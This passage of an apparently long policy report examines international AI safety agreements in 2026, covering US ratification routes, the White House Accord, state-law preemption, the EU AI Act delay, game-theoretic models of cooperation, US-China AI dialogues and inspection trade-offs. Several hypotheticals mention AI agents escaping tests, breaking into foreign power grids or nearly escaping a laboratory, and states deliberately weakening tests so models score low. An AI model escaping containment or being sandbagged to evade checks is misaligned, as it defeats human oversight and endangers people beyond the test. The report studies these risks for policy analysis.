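The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following Washington. But Britain wanted good relations with the new administration and so would have been unlikely to admit following its lead, which means the denial is not conclusive. By November 2026, Britain was willing to sign the Paris Declaration on AI safety without the United States.

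### The two-thirds vote and the ways round it

The US president has several ways to make an international commitment. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 take part. When the new Congress meets in January 2027 after the November 2026 midterms, Democrats will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

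| Route | Approval needed | Votes needed in the new Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of senators voting | All 56 Democratic senators and 11 Republicans |
| Agreement approved by ordinary law | President and a majority in both chambers, usually with 60 senators to end debate | A House majority, all 56 Democratic senators and 4 Republicans |
| Executive agreement | President, within existing legal powers | None |
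| Declaration without legal force | President | None |

Congress can make the second route easier by setting the procedure before talks begin. In 1974, it guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on trade agreements, so that members could not rewrite what other countries had already accepted.

The United States joined the Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi texts as political commitments, which do not need Senate approval. This is quick, but a later president can abandon the commitments just as quickly. The rule that treaties need a two-thirds Senate vote may have discouraged earlier administrations from seeking anything stronger. No treaty on testing frontier models has reached the Senate, so there is no direct evidence of how much the rule matters.

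### From 90 days to 30

Domestic resistance also weakened an American testing scheme that needed no vote in Congress. A draft executive order of May 2026 would have given the government up to 90 days with a new frontier model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump withdrew the draft amid concerns about American competitiveness, as reported in Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The consultancy EY attributes those concerns to White House officials and industry.

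Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, allows the government up to 30 days of early access to models. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory licensing or approval scheme, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Several leading developers had already agreed in May to give CAISI, the government's testing centre, early access to their models. They therefore accepted early access in some form, and the argument was over how long it should last and how much the government could demand.

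Foreign negotiators can get some idea from this episode of what Washington might accept. A treaty requiring 90 days of access would face opposition from many of the officials and companies that resisted 90 days at home, and it would also be compulsory. The order followed months of infighting within the administration, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), so a foreign government could not safely treat one department's view as the American position.

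### The White House Accord

The companies themselves had a large part in the next American text. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, each company is to:

- monitor what its models can do and prevent them from gaining unintended access to other systems;
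- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- use an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight.

The Accord is not legally enforceable, though the signatories left open the possibility of making it law later. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg started the discussions and circulated wording that became the Accord, according to a Semafor report cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

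Administration officials met the six companies on 3 December to discuss carrying it out. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have the board committees meet by that date, according to CNA (2026). On 4 December, all of these deadlines were still ahead, as was the deadline for a report on AI's risks and opportunities from the new interagency Super Intelligence Force. That report is due within 120 days of the force's creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

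The Accord makes outside auditing part of the administration's policy, which could help a negotiator seeking it in an international agreement. But the companies hire the auditors, and the announced terms give foreign testers no role. Company support also varies from text to text. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Accord and November's Paris Declaration on AI safety, Google and Meta signed only the Accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Declaration.

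### Lobbying and chips

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump, according to a Reuters report that Franzen cites. For the midterms, technology billionaires and corporate groups spent hundreds of millions of dollars supporting Republican candidates whom they saw as favourable to large data centres, according to CNBC's reporting in Mint's *US midterms 2026*. Republicans lost both chambers despite this spending.

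Chip makers have had more visible success with the president. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese customers, though none had shipped. The timing suggests that lobbying mattered, but Trump also wanted a share of the proceeds for the government.

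Congress reacted against that success. In November, a scandal over Huang's relationship with an executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset added to criticism of the chip sales. Members of both parties are trying to add export limits to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both support adding some restrictions.

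If that proposal became law, the president could no longer offer those chips in return for Chinese cooperation on testing. This would make American refusals more credible, but it would also rule out the most obvious trade between the two countries.

### State laws and attempts to override them

An American negotiator can promise more if federal law already requires developers to do something. Congress has not passed such a law, and much of the argument is about whether one should override the laws of individual states. The main attempts came in quick succession:

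- July 2025: The Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- November 2025: Republican lawmakers tried again to stop states from enforcing their laws, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reports.
- December 2025: Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
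- March 2026: The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- June 2026: Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would override some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). It would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). With those powers, a president could make promises about American developers that would otherwise depend on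 the developers' consent.

In November, Trahan released an outline in which states could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. Obernolte has not accepted her changes, and she may go ahead without him. The division is not simply between parties. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposes even a three-year override because AI changes so fast. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one standard for all 50 states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

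State laws may make a federal rule easier to accept. If many states adopt different requirements, complying with them costs companies more, so they have a reason to accept a stricter national standard than they would otherwise want. But pressure on states can also weaken their laws. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one based on giving people notice, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

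### The midterms

In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters approved more than 40 local measures restricting data centres. These results are weak evidence of how voters view international testing. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval procedures. Cato generally opposes regulation, but its point about the measures is sound. The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* attributes the Republican defeat mainly to high prices and the war with Iran.

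Democrats disagree on how far to go. Senator Mark Warner wants the standards agency NIST to lead a process for testing models, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Three House members, one of them a Republican, lead a new caucus on AI safety and innovation that has more than two dozen members.

The new Congress will probably want stricter rules than the old one, but Trump still conducts foreign policy and can veto bills. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Suppose that, on the earlier scale, the president would accept an agreement from 0 to 3 and Congress one from 2 to 7. An agreement that needs both would have to fall between 2 and 3, and Congress might reject a weaker one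 for doing too little. The midterms could therefore make a binding agreement harder to conclude while Trump is in office, even though they increased support for safety rules.

### The European Union's postponement

The EU has shown that even rules already in law need continuing support. Its AI Act was due to impose duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 August 2026. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both these duties and those for general-purpose models. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The European Parliament and the member states approved a delay that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The duties will now begin in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

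The companies thus got much of what they wanted on high-risk systems, while the duties on general-purpose models stayed. One possible reason is that the high-risk duties affect employers, banks and manufacturers throughout Europe, whereas the duties on frontier models affect only a few developers, most of them foreign. This would fit Putnam's claim that the range of acceptable rules depends on who bears the burden.

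Late technical standards also explain well why the EU delayed the high-risk rules but not the duties for general-purpose models. European standards bodies had not finished the standards that companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules, while the code of practice for general-purpose models was ready in July 2025. Lobbying may still have played a part, since companies used the missing standards to argue for delay.

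### Does the idea fit China?

China's legislature formally approves important treaties, but in practice it does not block what the leadership has decided. Putnam's concept of ratification also applies outside democracies. He mentioned Japan in 1930, where the military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. He also predicted that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship would find it harder to convince others that opposition at home prevented a deal.

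Ministries and companies can still affect Chinese policy. In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, published draft rules that would have required generative AI providers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. Chinese companies and researchers criticised the draft. That July, it and six other agencies issued final rules that called on providers to take effective measures to improve the data, and that exempted systems not offered to the public.

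Chinese companies and the leadership may also differ over chips. The American approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which suggests that both firms were interested, while Beijing was encouraging companies to rely on Chinese suppliers. Any agreement would need agencies to carry it out. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key measure of success would be whether Chinese and American officials could turn their leaders' agreements into working arrangements.

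The two-level idea therefore applies to China, but outsiders can rarely measure the win-set there because ministries usually settle their differences in private. In the United States, outsiders can count likely Senate votes.

### What surveys can and cannot show

Public support for international rules appears to be broad. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. About 70% said AI regulation was necessary. When asked what kinds of regulation they expected, 76% supported international laws and regulation, compared with 69% for regulation by national governments.

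These answers do not show that a treaty would be ratified. People can favour international rules in general and still object to foreign inspectors, higher costs or a deal with China once a government proposes a specific treaty. Surveys also measure support for a policy more easily than whether people would change their vote over it. The survey ended just before the United States refused to sign in Paris, and well before the AI incidents of 2026, so opinion may have changed.

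Legislatures also weigh opinion differently from surveys, so the US Senate could reject an agreement that most of the public supports. The 17 least populous states have less than 8% of the country's people but elect 34 senators, enough to block a treaty.

### Is the explanation circular?

Critics object that researchers often infer a win-set from the result it is supposed to explain. These researchers conclude that a deal was acceptable at home if the government signed it and unacceptable if the government refused. No outcome could contradict this reasoning, so it can't explain why the government signed or refused. Putnam made a similar complaint about theories that explained foreign policy by the "strength" of a state and then judged that strength by what the state achieved.

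The best reply is to estimate the range of what a government can get accepted at home before the result is known, using votes, voting rules, earlier drafts and public commitments. For instance, the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws suggested that Congress would not accept a broad override of those laws. Republicans tried again that November, but a year later no override had become law. The vote was an imperfect measure, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate supporter, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

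The Paris refusal was harder to predict this way. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, which was good evidence that a Trump administration would resist new safety commitments. But nobody could have predicted from the platform that the administration would reject the Paris text and then endorse the New Delhi text a year later. Analysts seldom have even that much advance evidence for China, and most estimates of what Beijing could accept rely on what it has already signed.

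## Choosing a common rule and keeping to it

Two governments that can each get a deal accepted at home still have to agree on one rule and then follow it. Sometimes they struggle to agree because each side wants the rule that suits it best. In other cases, the difficulty comes after they agree, when one side can gain by secretly breaking the rule. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, treats these as different problems. Inspectors, for example, can help with cheating but not with choosing which state's test to adopt.

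### Two states with two test methods

In a *coordination problem*, every party gains from a common rule and none gains by leaving it, but they may disagree on which rule to choose. Suppose states A and B each have a method for testing whether a model can break into a company's network. With a common method, developers would run the test once and each state could understand the other's results. But each state would prefer its own method because its testers already know it. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

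| | B uses A's method | B uses B's method |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's method** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's method** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both states use A's method, B gets 2, and it would get 0 by going back to its own. B therefore keeps using A's method without needing to be monitored, although it would prefer the 3 it would get if both used B's method. The same is true of A if both use B's method. We cannot predict from the payoffs alone which method the two states will adopt.

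The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that power decides which common rule states choose. He studied broadcasting, telecommunications, the radio spectrum and satellite observation. In these areas, governments mostly disagreed over which point to choose on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes at which no state can gain without another losing. A powerful state can decide who takes part, move first, or use threats and rewards to change what the others stand to gain. If A builds its whole testing system around its own method and clearly will not change it, B does best to follow and accept 2.

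A common rule may also fail to appear when powerful states have little need for one. States with observation satellites could photograph other countries without asking, so they had little reason to seek an agreement, and none emerged. By contrast, even strong states needed others to stay off their radio frequencies, because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. Governments agreed on rules for the radio spectrum, and developing countries later used their votes in the International Telecommunication Union to have some frequencies and satellite positions reserved for them.

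Evaluating frontier AI resembles both cases. The United States can test American models without anyone's help, just as it could photograph the earth. But an AI agent that escapes from a test in one country can disrupt computers in another, much as a badly placed transmitter can interfere with radio signals across a border. If Krasner is right, we would therefore expect states to be more interested in rules on incidents than in rules on domestic testing.

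The Network's guidance, which builds on NIST's earlier draft, is consistent with the point about moving first. It is weaker evidence of pressure, because the other members may have thought the draft was good. States can also divide the choices between them. If A and B use A's method for cyberattacks and B's for biological risks, and both tests matter equally, each gets 5 in total. The Network divided its testing work in a similar way, with Singapore leading the tests on fraud and Britain leading those on cybersecurity.

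In *Setting International Standards* (2003), Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe doubted that the size of a country's economy or market explains whose preferred standard is adopted. They looked at ISO and IEC, where each country has one member body. In much of Europe, companies work through a single national standards body that represents the country internationally. Companies therefore hear of proposals early enough to change the drafts. In the United States, hundreds of private organisations write standards, often in competition, and the American National Standards Institute, which represents the country in ISO, has little authority over them. As a result, American companies tended to join the process late and pay more to switch to the resulting standard. Their survey of American and European firms broadly supported this account.

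The argument applies more to AI standards in ISO/IEC than to the Network. The United States has a single government testing centre, CAISI, so the division among its private standards bodies is less of a disadvantage in the Network. China's centralised standards system should help it in ISO/IEC, but China had no part in the Network's choice of methods. A state that wants a particular method adopted should therefore care which body makes the choice.

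### When each side gains by cheating

In an *enforcement problem*, each party gains by secretly breaking a rule, even though all prefer the rule to having none. Suppose states A and B agree to keep all training runs below a compute cap. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both keep to the cap and 1 if both break it and race. If only one breaks it, that state gains a lead and gets 5, while the other gets 0.

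| | B keeps to the cap | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by breaking the cap whatever B does: 5 instead of 3 if B keeps to it, and 1 instead of 0 if B breaks it. B faces the same choice. If they play this *prisoner's dilemma* only once, both break the cap and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had kept to it.

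Restraint can last if the states face the choice again and again. Suppose each keeps to the cap until it finds that the other has broken it, and then races for good. Let *w* be the weight that a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. At *w* = 0.8, a benefit in the next period counts for 80% as much as the same benefit now. The value of lasting restraint is

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)

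A state that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later period:

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w / (1 − w)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating if 3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w). Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so *w* must be at least 0.5.

If the other side needs four periods to discover the cheating and respond, the cheater collects 5 four times before its payoff falls to 1. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4w⁴, so w⁴ must be at least 0.5 and *w* at least about 0.84. For a government with *w* = 0.8, restraint is worth 15. Cheating is worth 9 if the response comes after one period and about 16.8 if it comes after four, so that government would keep the deal in the first case and break it in the second. Whether a cap is possible may therefore depend on how quickly inspectors can detect a hidden training run.

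The threat in this model is also harsher than most real ones. Racing forever also hurts the state that carries out the punishment. That state might prefer to forgive the cheater and start again, and a cheater that expects forgiveness has less to fear. The weight *w* can also be low for reasons unrelated to patience. On 20 November 2026 Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). (SI, for "super intelligence", is his preferred name for AI.) A government that took this literally and thought victory was near would expect no later periods in which anyone could punish it.

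### Holding out for better terms

A long future can help states cooperate, but James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that it also gives them a reason to delay. States have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and the longer they expect the terms to last, the more it is worth holding out for good ones.

The two test methods illustrate his point. Suppose B can either accept A's method now and get 2 in every period, or refuse, get 0 until A gives in, and then get 3 in every period. With *w* = 0.9, accepting is worth 20, while holding out is worth about 21.9 if it takes three periods and about 19.7 if it takes four. B should therefore wait up to three periods if it is sure that A will then yield. If A reasons the same way, both wait. With *w* = 0.5, accepting is worth 4 and waiting even one period is worth only 3. A weight of 0.9 is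 high enough to sustain the compute cap despite slow detection, but it also gives each side a reason to block agreement on a test.

Fearon's argument also helps in judging vague agreements. It implies that two states have little reason to haggle over a promise that neither expects to keep. Hard bargaining can therefore be a sign that governments expect the result to bind them, and a quick agreement may mean that they expect the wording to have little effect on what they do.

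### Does a rival's gain count as a loss?

The payoffs above assume that each state cares only about its own result. Joseph Grieco disputed this in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), arguing that a state may refuse a deal that benefits both sides if its partner would benefit more, because the partner could later use its gains against it. He expressed the state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and *k* is how much the state minds the gap.

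With *k* = 1, breaking the cap alone is worth 10 instead of 5, because the cheater also values its lead. Joint restraint is still worth 3, since neither side gets ahead. For restraint to last, *w* must be at least 0.78, even if detection takes only one period. Adopting the other side's test method is worth 1 instead of 2, which is still better than having no common method. A state would refuse it only if *k* were above 2. The objection therefore weakens the case for compute caps much more than the case for shared tests.

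Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, replied that worries about relative gains matter most when there are only two states. With many, a state that refuses a useful deal falls behind all those that accept it. His reply is less helpful here than in trade, because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in frontier AI. A better reply is that some dangers come from outside their rivalry. Preventing a criminal group from using an AI model to attack hospitals in both countries would help both and need not change who leads.

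A state that feels safely ahead may also worry less. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, as The Straits Times reported, that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks with China. By the same reasoning, talks could become harder if China caught up.

### Which proposals are which

| Proposal | What states must choose together | What a state could gain by cheating | Main problem |
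|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Tasks, settings and scoring | Little, unless a result triggers a duty | Coordination |
| Incident alerts | What counts as an incident, and whom to call | Concealment of an embarrassing fault | Mostly coordination |
| Compute reporting | How to count FLOP | Concealment of a large training run | Both |
| Compute caps | The level of the cap | A lead over states that keep to it | Enforcement |

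A proposal that at first needs only agreement on a common rule can also need enforcement once governments attach consequences to it. Two institutes that only want to compare results have no reason to run a test badly. But if a high score would keep a country's best model off the market, that country has a reason to lower the score by using weak prompts or allowing few attempts.

Whether a government reports an incident depends on how likely the incident is to be discovered. Suppose admitting a fault causes a government 2 points of embarrassment, while hiding a fault that later comes to light causes 10. Hiding the fault is then the better choice only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. A government would probably report an agent that had broken into a foreign power grid, since the other side would notice anyway, but it might stay silent about one that nearly escaped from a laboratory.

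### Beijing, May 2026

Choosing a common rule and keeping to it is hardest for the United States and China, because each has the most to gain from getting ahead of the other. Their governments held a first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, which both called constructive (Xu and Yang, 2024, *Talks open window for cooperation*). Six months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the formal talks on AI risks lapsed and did not restart until Trump's second term, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

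Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). China's account was broader and less definite. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI and spoke of promoting AI development and improving AI governance. The announcement gave no agenda. Neither side signed anything on AI (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

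The United States and China may both want to keep models from criminals and terrorists, but a strict protocol for doing so could burden China more. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. This may be one reason Beijing preferred to talk about governance in general.

### Washington, September 2026

American and Chinese trade teams led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September and held the first session of the new AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time.

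Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September. According to China's account, as reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The governments then announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents.

The American and Chinese texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same except for the names. The White House calls the first item the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American text schedules the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese one "in November 2026". The White House added that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Asked about the wording, China's foreign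 ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but kept using its own, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

The two names are a small coordination problem that the governments could leave unsolved, because translating one into the other is easy. Leaving the meaning of "incident" open would cause more trouble. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House text does not define the term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody had explained what notice each side would have to give the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the line. If Washington expects a call about every escaped agent and Beijing expects one only about attacks on infrastructure,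 Washington could wrongly take Beijing's silence to mean that no agent has escaped.

They also disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI and wanted the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Both governments could still take part because talking did not commit either one to the other's plan.

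On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that he planned for the dialogue to include the exchange of testing practices, talks on preserving human control, and a direct channel for serious incidents. He did not say whether the channel was already working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). An exchange of testing practices needs little enforcement, because a state can learn from what it hears even if the other side holds something back. But this also means that states could withhold the most useful material, since the best tests for cyberattack or biological risks reveal a good deal about what a country's models can do.

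### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). VOA reported that Trump, in remarks at the summit, opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

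A day later in Washington, Trump announced the "joint guardrails", which he said were for "the two of us", according to KJZZ. This can be reconciled with his Shenzhen remarks, because a rule between two governments creates no global regulator and either can leave it. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, thought that Washington wanted the two countries to manage risks together while the US kept its technological advantage. Such a rule fits Xi's aims less well if he also wants the UN to have the central role that his foreign ministry supports.

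The understanding on humans in military decisions comes from Bessent's CNBC interview the same day. He added that AI should not authorise major operations by itself. His account goes further than the Biden–Xi understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But according to VOA, no written statement from the talks included the understanding he described. Centrum.cz points out in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that China's account mentioned human control in general and named no military limits. The Czech outlet also asks whether one approval for a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike.

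That Thursday, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration repeating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", so the summit format does not explain why the military understanding on AI had no text. Bessent may have made a loose exchange sound firmer than it was, or the two sides may not have agreed on wording.

### Did the two sides choose what was easy to keep?

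Most of what they announced needs little enforcement, because neither government gains much by secretly leaving a dialogue, and neither can use a telephone line to build a better model. On trade, by contrast, the same leaders agreed to tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods in each direction, and Beijing tied larger farm purchases to those cuts. Both sides bargained over trade figures that customs records can confirm, but they announced no figures on AI. This is roughly what we would expect from Fearon's argument if neither side thought the AI texts would bind it.

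The military understanding fits this pattern less well, because it is an enforcement problem and the two presidents took it up anyway, if Bessent is right. Keeping a human in the decision takes time, so an army that secretly removed the human might act faster than its opponent. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says that China's armed forces have sought this kind of speed from AI. But the understanding was also the least developed item. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments seem to have been willing to discuss a demanding rule, but not yet to put it in a form that either could enforce.

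Ease of enforcement cannot be the whole explanation, because items that were easy to enforce have failed too. The Geneva dialogue needed no inspectors, yet the two governments let it lapse for two years. The incident channel should have been simple to set up, but seven weeks after the announcement Bessent was still describing it as a plan. Low priority, distrust or a change of president can stop cooperation even when nobody would gain by cheating. The two governments may also have chosen these topics because their fear of hackers, terrorists and runaway agents outweighs their reluctance to talk. Shared dangers tend to produce rules that need little enforcement, so the announcements alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

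A written compute limit with inspections would be strong evidence against the view that Washington and Beijing choose only rules that are easy to keep. So would records of serious bargaining over such a limit, even if the talks failed, because governments that avoid hard items would not spend months on one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. On that view, easy items could prepare the way for harder ones, though Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

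On 4 December, it was unclear whether the dialogue session due in November had met separately from the leaders' talks, and the guardrails still had no public text. Trump has said that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami later in the month, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Defining "incident" and listing the officials to call would make the September channel usable without requiring much more trust between the two sides. But if they promised to hold back any model that failed a test, each government would need some way of knowing what the other had trained.

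## Verification and what inspection reveals

*Verification* means checking whether another state keeps to an agreement. Suppose the United States and China agree on a compute cap. Verification would involve Chinese officials checking the American figures, or American officials checking the Chinese ones. It is easy to confuse with domestic monitoring, in which a state supervises its own firms, for example by requiring an American developer to report its compute totals to the Commerce Department. It is also easy to confuse with evaluation, in which an institute tests the finished model.

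Domestic reports and test results can serve as evidence, but a rival has little reason to believe them without checking. Testing the products that a country's firms offer to the public is not enough either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that such tests would miss AI that a state uses in private, for example for cyberattacks, and would not show how developers trained a model.

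### The transparency and security trade-off

A compute cap is easier to sustain when violations are detected quickly, so a state that wants a cap to last could let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why states so seldom let inspectors examine their weapons.

Rivals that both build weapons could often have kept the same balance of power by agreement and saved the expense. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they build anyway, because a state can prove its compliance by giving the other side enough access. But inspectors see more than they came to check. Someone who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. A deal must therefore meet two requirements:

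- Transparency: the chance of catching a violation must be high enough that cheating does not pay.
- Security: what inspectors learn must not help their government so much that it would rather attack or out-arm the inspected state than keep the deal.

States can reach a deal without inspectors if satellites and spies can see enough to verify compliance. Otherwise, they need a level of access that reveals enough to verify compliance but not so much that it endangers the inspected state's security. If no such level exists, they will not reach a deal, even though both would gain from one.

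Leaving aside the discount on later periods, the condition for transparency is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit the cheater loses if the deal ends, G is what it gains from success, and k is the cost of trying. With λ = 0.2, S = 5, G = 10 and k = 0.5, τ must be at least 12.5% to deter cheating. For a weapon that can be developed faster, with λ = 0.4, τ must be at least 50%. If any access giving more than a 30% chance of detection would expose too many secrets, the two states could agree to limit the slower weapon but not the faster one.

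Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not limit aircraft or armies. Factories could switch from making civilian aircraft to making bombers, so limits would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were.

Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Access to that office could have shown whether Iraq was complying, but it could also have helped someone kill Saddam.

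A better-designed inspection can sometimes make a deal possible. In talks on medium-range nuclear missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. Later in the decade it proposed access to only one production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership had also come to see inspections as less dangerous, and the two sides signed a treaty.

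Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but this figure does not measure how often the trade-off alone prevents a deal. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. The missile treaty fits that explanation too, since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, between the failed talks and the successful ones.

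### Which check on AI would reveal most?

The trade-off is worst when a capability is small, quick to produce, hard to tell from civilian activity and close to other secrets. AI has most of these features. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes another difficulty in that states want to restrict military technology without losing its civilian uses. The same chips can run a hospital's software or train a model for cyberattacks.

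How much an inspection exposes depends on what the inspectors check.

| Check | What inspectors need | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Entry to data centres, or location signals from the chips | A site's layout and security; the country's total computing power |
| Auditing a training run | Records of chip use, and perhaps code and data | Training methods, private data and commercial secrets |
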